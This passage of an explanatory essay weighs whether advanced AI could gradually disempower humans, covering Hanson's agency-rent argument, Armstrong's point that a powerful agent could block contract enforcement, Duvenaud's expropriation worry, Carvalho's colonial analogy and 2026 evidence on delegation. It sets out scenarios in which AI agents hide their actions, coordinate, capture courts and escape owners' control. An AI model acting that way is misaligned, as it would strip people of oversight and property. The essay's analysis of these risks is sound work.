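With a 3% return, everything would take ten times as long. People become much richer in every row, as Hanson expects, but they still end up with only half of the world's capital. That is relative disempowerment, and it needs neither theft nor a war. (People who saved more could slow it down, and the AIs could save nothing if the law gave them no right to property.)

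### Are smarter agents more dangerous?

For Christiano's fear to be justified, people would have to become worse off overall because their agents had become more capable. Higher rents alone would not be enough. Hanson said he knew of no support for this in the large economic literature on agency, which usually assumes that agents are perfectly rational and still finds modest rents. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who has to hire people to manage a kingdom, and suspected that the child would be better off with more capable advisers to choose from.

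An example from France supports his view. Louis XIV became king at four, and his chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, made a vast fortune while running the country. But Mazarin also defeated a series of revolts and left Louis a strong kingdom. In England, Edward V became king at twelve in 1483. Within three months his uncle Richard, who was supposed to be protecting him, had taken the throne, and Edward was never seen again. Two cases can't show which outcome is more likely. That would require comparing how often advisers overthrew child rulers with how often they overthrew adults.

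Most of the models leave out what Richard did. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that they assume someone will enforce the contract, which a powerful enough agent could prevent. Hanson answered that economists have some models in which a principal of limited intelligence hires a perfectly rational agent, and that these don't show huge extra rents either. But his answer addresses the agent's cleverness rather than its use of force, and he accepted that the literature usually doesn't model norms and laws.

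Hanson's list of what makes agents hard to control is also less reassuring than his conclusion. Agents tend to earn higher rents when they can hide more of what they do, when they have few substitutes, and when they can easily coordinate. A world that relies on copies of a few AI models could meet all three conditions.

Competition stops an AI manager from taking too much, since the owner can replace it with another, but it also puts an owner who pays for close supervision at a disadvantage. If human checks add 5% to a company's costs and its profit margin is 4%, it can't afford them unless its competitors pay for them too.

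### Would people keep their property?

Even low rents would be little comfort if AIs, or the governments they served, stopped respecting human ownership. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud raised this concern in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He imagined a small group of "legacy humans" who legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times as large as today's, but who don't produce or decide anything. He compared them to kings who once had absolute power and became figureheads.

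Duvenaud didn't think expropriation was certain, because supporting people would be very cheap. If the economy grew a thousandfold, giving people an income equal to all of today's world output would take 0.1% of the new output. But rich countries have long had a target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, and most fall well short.

The law may protect people better than generosity would, especially if AIs have legal rights and rely on the same courts. But the owners Duvenaud worries about would be easy to single out, because taking their wealth wouldn't stop any factory from working.

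Hanson's answer therefore works well against dishonest managers, who take part of the income while courts still protect the owner. It works less well if the courts start to serve someone else. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect that change, and Hanson's evidence that rents have been modest comes from a world in which governments still needed people.

### Is colonisation the right comparison?

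In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) presented a similar outcome as unlikely but catastrophic. He thought the greater danger might come from AI's owners rather than from AI that escapes control. He argued that the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies, whose economies and cultures broke down together.

He described three mechanisms. The first is economic concentration. Governments want growth and fear falling behind rival countries, so they exempt AI companies from many of the usual rules. The companies then absorb energy, logistics and other industries, and become partners of the security services. Eventually they could punish a whole country by cutting off its access to AI.

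The second is the end of mutual dependence between the rich and everyone else. Carvalho notes that the advanced economies built welfare states partly to head off socialist revolutions. Once elites no longer needed workers or soldiers, they would have less reason to pay for schools or a basic income. This mechanism is close to the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, except that Kulveit and colleagues attribute it to a whole system that nobody controls rather than to human elites.

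The third mechanism is that people may become less capable, as Carvalho suggests. Most forecasts instead compare AI with a fixed standard of human ability. If nobody expects to earn a living from a skill, fewer people will learn it, and the young will have fewer successful adults to copy. He expects that output could even shrink. That would undermine Hanson's reassurance in another way, since owners can easily afford high rents only if the economy grows.

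Colonial rule varied with what the colonisers wanted. In Mexico, the Spaniards lived on native labour and tribute, so they had a reason to keep native communities working. In Australia, British settlers mainly wanted land, and they drove Aboriginal people off much of it. An AI economy that needs land and energy but not human workers looks more like the Australian case.

But the colonisers arrived with their own governments and armies, and indigenous peoples had no vote in London or Madrid. Today's AI companies operate under elected governments, and many people own shares in these companies through pension funds. Carvalho himself sees competition policy as a critical remedy, which assumes that governments will still be able to use it. His first mechanism also depends on the leading companies staying well ahead, which would be difficult in a market as competitive as today's. The other two mechanisms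 would work even if AI were cheap and widely available.

### How would this differ from ordinary economic change?

People have always delegated. Passengers don't fly the plane, and most shareholders never meet the managers who run their companies. Delegation differs from permanent disempowerment, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), because people who delegate normally keep ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Permanent disempowerment requires losing both meaningful influence and any realistic means of getting it back.

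So neither mass unemployment nor a rise in the share of income going to owners of capital would be enough by itself. Voters who had lost their jobs would still have influence if they could tax AI companies and have the money spent as they wished. But people could also be prosperous and hold regular elections while their votes made no difference.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income and the share of corporate decisions that AIs make. Labour's share is easy to find but changes for many reasons. The share of decisions is more relevant to control, but it's hard to say what counts as a decision. If AI agents make 4,000 choices a day and a manager has time to check only 40, the manager may still be formally responsible for all of them.

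Most of the evidence from 2026 is about tasks. In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed American adults, published in August, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. This shows that AI is replacing some of the help workers got from other people, but the workers may still choose the task and judge the result. The finding doesn't measure how often AI decides whom to hire or which product to drop.

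*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for something closer to a loss of personal control. It counted conversations that might distort people's view of reality, replace their own values, or lead them to act against those values, but didn't treat relying on an AI as disempowering in itself. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. With more than a billion people using AI, even that rate could affect many of them. But harm to individual users is different from losing control of a government, which the paper describes as a more permanent and structural kind of disempowerment.

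None of this evidence suggests that people have already lost the ability to take decisions back. OpenAI's managers stopped the company's most important training for nearly two weeks this autumn. Carrying on without its AI would be a harder test for an organisation. Maersk kept much of its cargo moving in 2017 because its staff still knew how to do the work without computers. A company that had left such work to AI for ten years might be legally free to switch the AI off but have nobody who could take over.
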